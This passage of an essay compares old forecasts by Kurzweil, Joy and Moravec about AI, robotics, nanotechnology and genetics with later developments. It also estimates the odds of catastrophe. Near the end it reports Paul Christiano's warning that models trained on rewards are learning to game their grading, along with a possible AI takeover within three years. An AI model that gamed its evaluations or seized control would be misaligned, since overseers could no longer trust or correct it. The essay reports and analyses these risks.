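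A loss would not necessarily mean that Kurzweil was wrong about intelligence. To win, a computer has to hide what it does better than people, such as answering hard questions in seconds. Kurzweil's rules let it invent a life history, but it must pass as human through six hours of questioning, two with each judge. A model could do most intellectual work better than people and still fail because its developers never trained it to pretend to be human.

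Kurzweil has hardly changed his dates. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his 2005 book as expecting a machine to pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s". *The Singularity Is Nearer*, from 2024, keeps human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), from the Hungarian news site itmania.hu, reports that he repeated both dates in September 2026 and expects people to multiply their intelligence a million times by merging with AI. Most researchers in 1999 thought 2029 was far too early, but after METR's assessment the AI Futures Project considers it rather late.

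### Which of the three technologies kept to the schedule?

Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics have developed at very different speeds. Nanotechnology has advanced much more slowly than either man expected. Smalley and Drexler never settled whether assemblers are possible, and nobody has come close to building one. In 2017 chemists at the University of Manchester made a molecule with a movable arm that could assemble any of four products on command. The chemists added each ingredient to the solution it worked in, and the molecule could not copy itself.

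Kurzweil's brain nanobots, which he expected by 2029, are just as far away. The implant that Neuralink began testing in people in 2024 has 1,024 electrodes, and a surgical robot has to insert it through a hole in the skull. Paralyzed patients have used it to control a computer, which is closer to the modest early projects Vinge proposed than to the merger of humans and machines Kurzweil predicted.

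AI software has advanced somewhat faster than Kurzweil and Joy expected, but robots have lagged behind Moravec's schedule. Kurzweil and Joy predicted human-level machines in about 2029 or 2030, and in 2026 AI was already beating mathematicians at some of their hardest problems. Moravec expected robots to match a lizard by about 2010 and a mouse by about 2020. Robot vacuum cleaners arrived on time, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. But when the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

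AI programs can learn from plentiful text and computer code, and they can attempt a task millions of times at little cost. A robot has to practice with real objects, which break, or in simulations that leave out details. Nobody has built a robot that can make another from raw materials, so the step from an intelligent robot to a robot species, which Joy called "small," still looks large. A capable AI could do harm without a body, though, by acting through computers and the people who use them.

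Genetics has come closest to the pace both men expected. Reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, so the price halved roughly every 14 months, faster than the price of computing fell. Writing DNA has also become cheaper, but more slowly. Medicine has taken longer to benefit. Joy thought genetic engineering might "soon provide treatments, if not outright cures, for most diseases", but regulators did not approve the first therapy using CRISPR, a precise method of editing genes, until late 2023. It treats two inherited blood disorders.

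### Was Joy wrong about an engineered plague?

No engineered disease is known to have caused an epidemic in the twenty-six years since Joy's essay. But the ability to engineer one, which worried Joy, has spread much as he and Kurzweil predicted. In 2002, researchers in New York built a working poliovirus from its published sequence with mail-order DNA. A Canadian team later did the same with horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox, for about $100,000. In September 2025, researchers in California reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of them worked.

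Trained biologists did all of this in good laboratories, so it does not yet support Joy's claim that "knowledge alone" would be enough. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans, also required more than knowledge. The FBI concluded that one man, Bruce Ivins, sent them. He fits Joy's picture of an extreme individual, but he was an expert at an Army laboratory with access to existing anthrax, and anthrax does not spread from person to person.

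COVID-19 is harder to classify because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus reached people from animals or through a laboratory accident. American agencies agree that nobody developed it as a weapon. If an accident caused the pandemic and its more than seven million reported deaths, Joy's warning about accidents came true in part. If the virus came from animals, the pandemic isn't evidence for or against his forecast.

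The absence of an engineered plague is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose someone in 2000 put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent over the next 50 years, spread evenly over the period. The chance of getting through the first 26 years would then be

0.5^(26/50) ≈ 0.70

so a quiet start was the likely outcome even on that gloomy estimate. A person who began equally torn between this estimate and no risk at all should now give the gloomy one a probability of 0.70 ÷ 1.70, or about 41 percent. That is a real change, but a small one. It becomes smaller still if the danger grows as the technology improves, because then most of the risk lies in the later years.

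### The odds of survival, then and now

The estimates Joy quoted are hard to compare because they cover different periods. He cited the philosopher John Leslie for a risk of extinction of "at least 30 percent" but did not give the period. Leslie meant the next five centuries. If the risk were constant, that would be about 7 percent per century, and a little under 2 percent for the years from 2000 to 2026. Kurzweil's "better than even" chance of survival had no date attached and is consistent with any risk below 50 percent.

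Joy gave no percentage in the essay. If the 30 to 50 percent that a listener noted at Stanford covers the two generations he mentioned to The Washington Post, or about 50 years, the calculation above uses his higher figure. None of these numbers came from a model or a record of similar events, since no technological species is known to have died out. They reflect how worried an informed person was. They also can't be fully tested, because if the most pessimistic one were right, nobody would be left to record it.

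The warnings of November 2026 are about AI alone and cover a much shorter period. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that he was worried because training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

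Christiano's reason is more specific than Joy's doubt that engineers could make a thinking robot behave as planned. He pointed to a fault in a method that companies use every day, and researchers can study that fault and perhaps fix it. However, he did not say what "high" meant, and a takeover would not necessarily mean extinction, since people might survive under machines they could not overrule.

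In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. This is compatible with what Christiano said, because he was talking about the models of the next three years.

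The three-year period in his warning ends in November 2029, a few weeks before Kurzweil's bet does. If "high" means 30 percent, three years without what he warned of would count against his warning about as much as the past twenty-six years have counted against the highest figure attributed to Joy.
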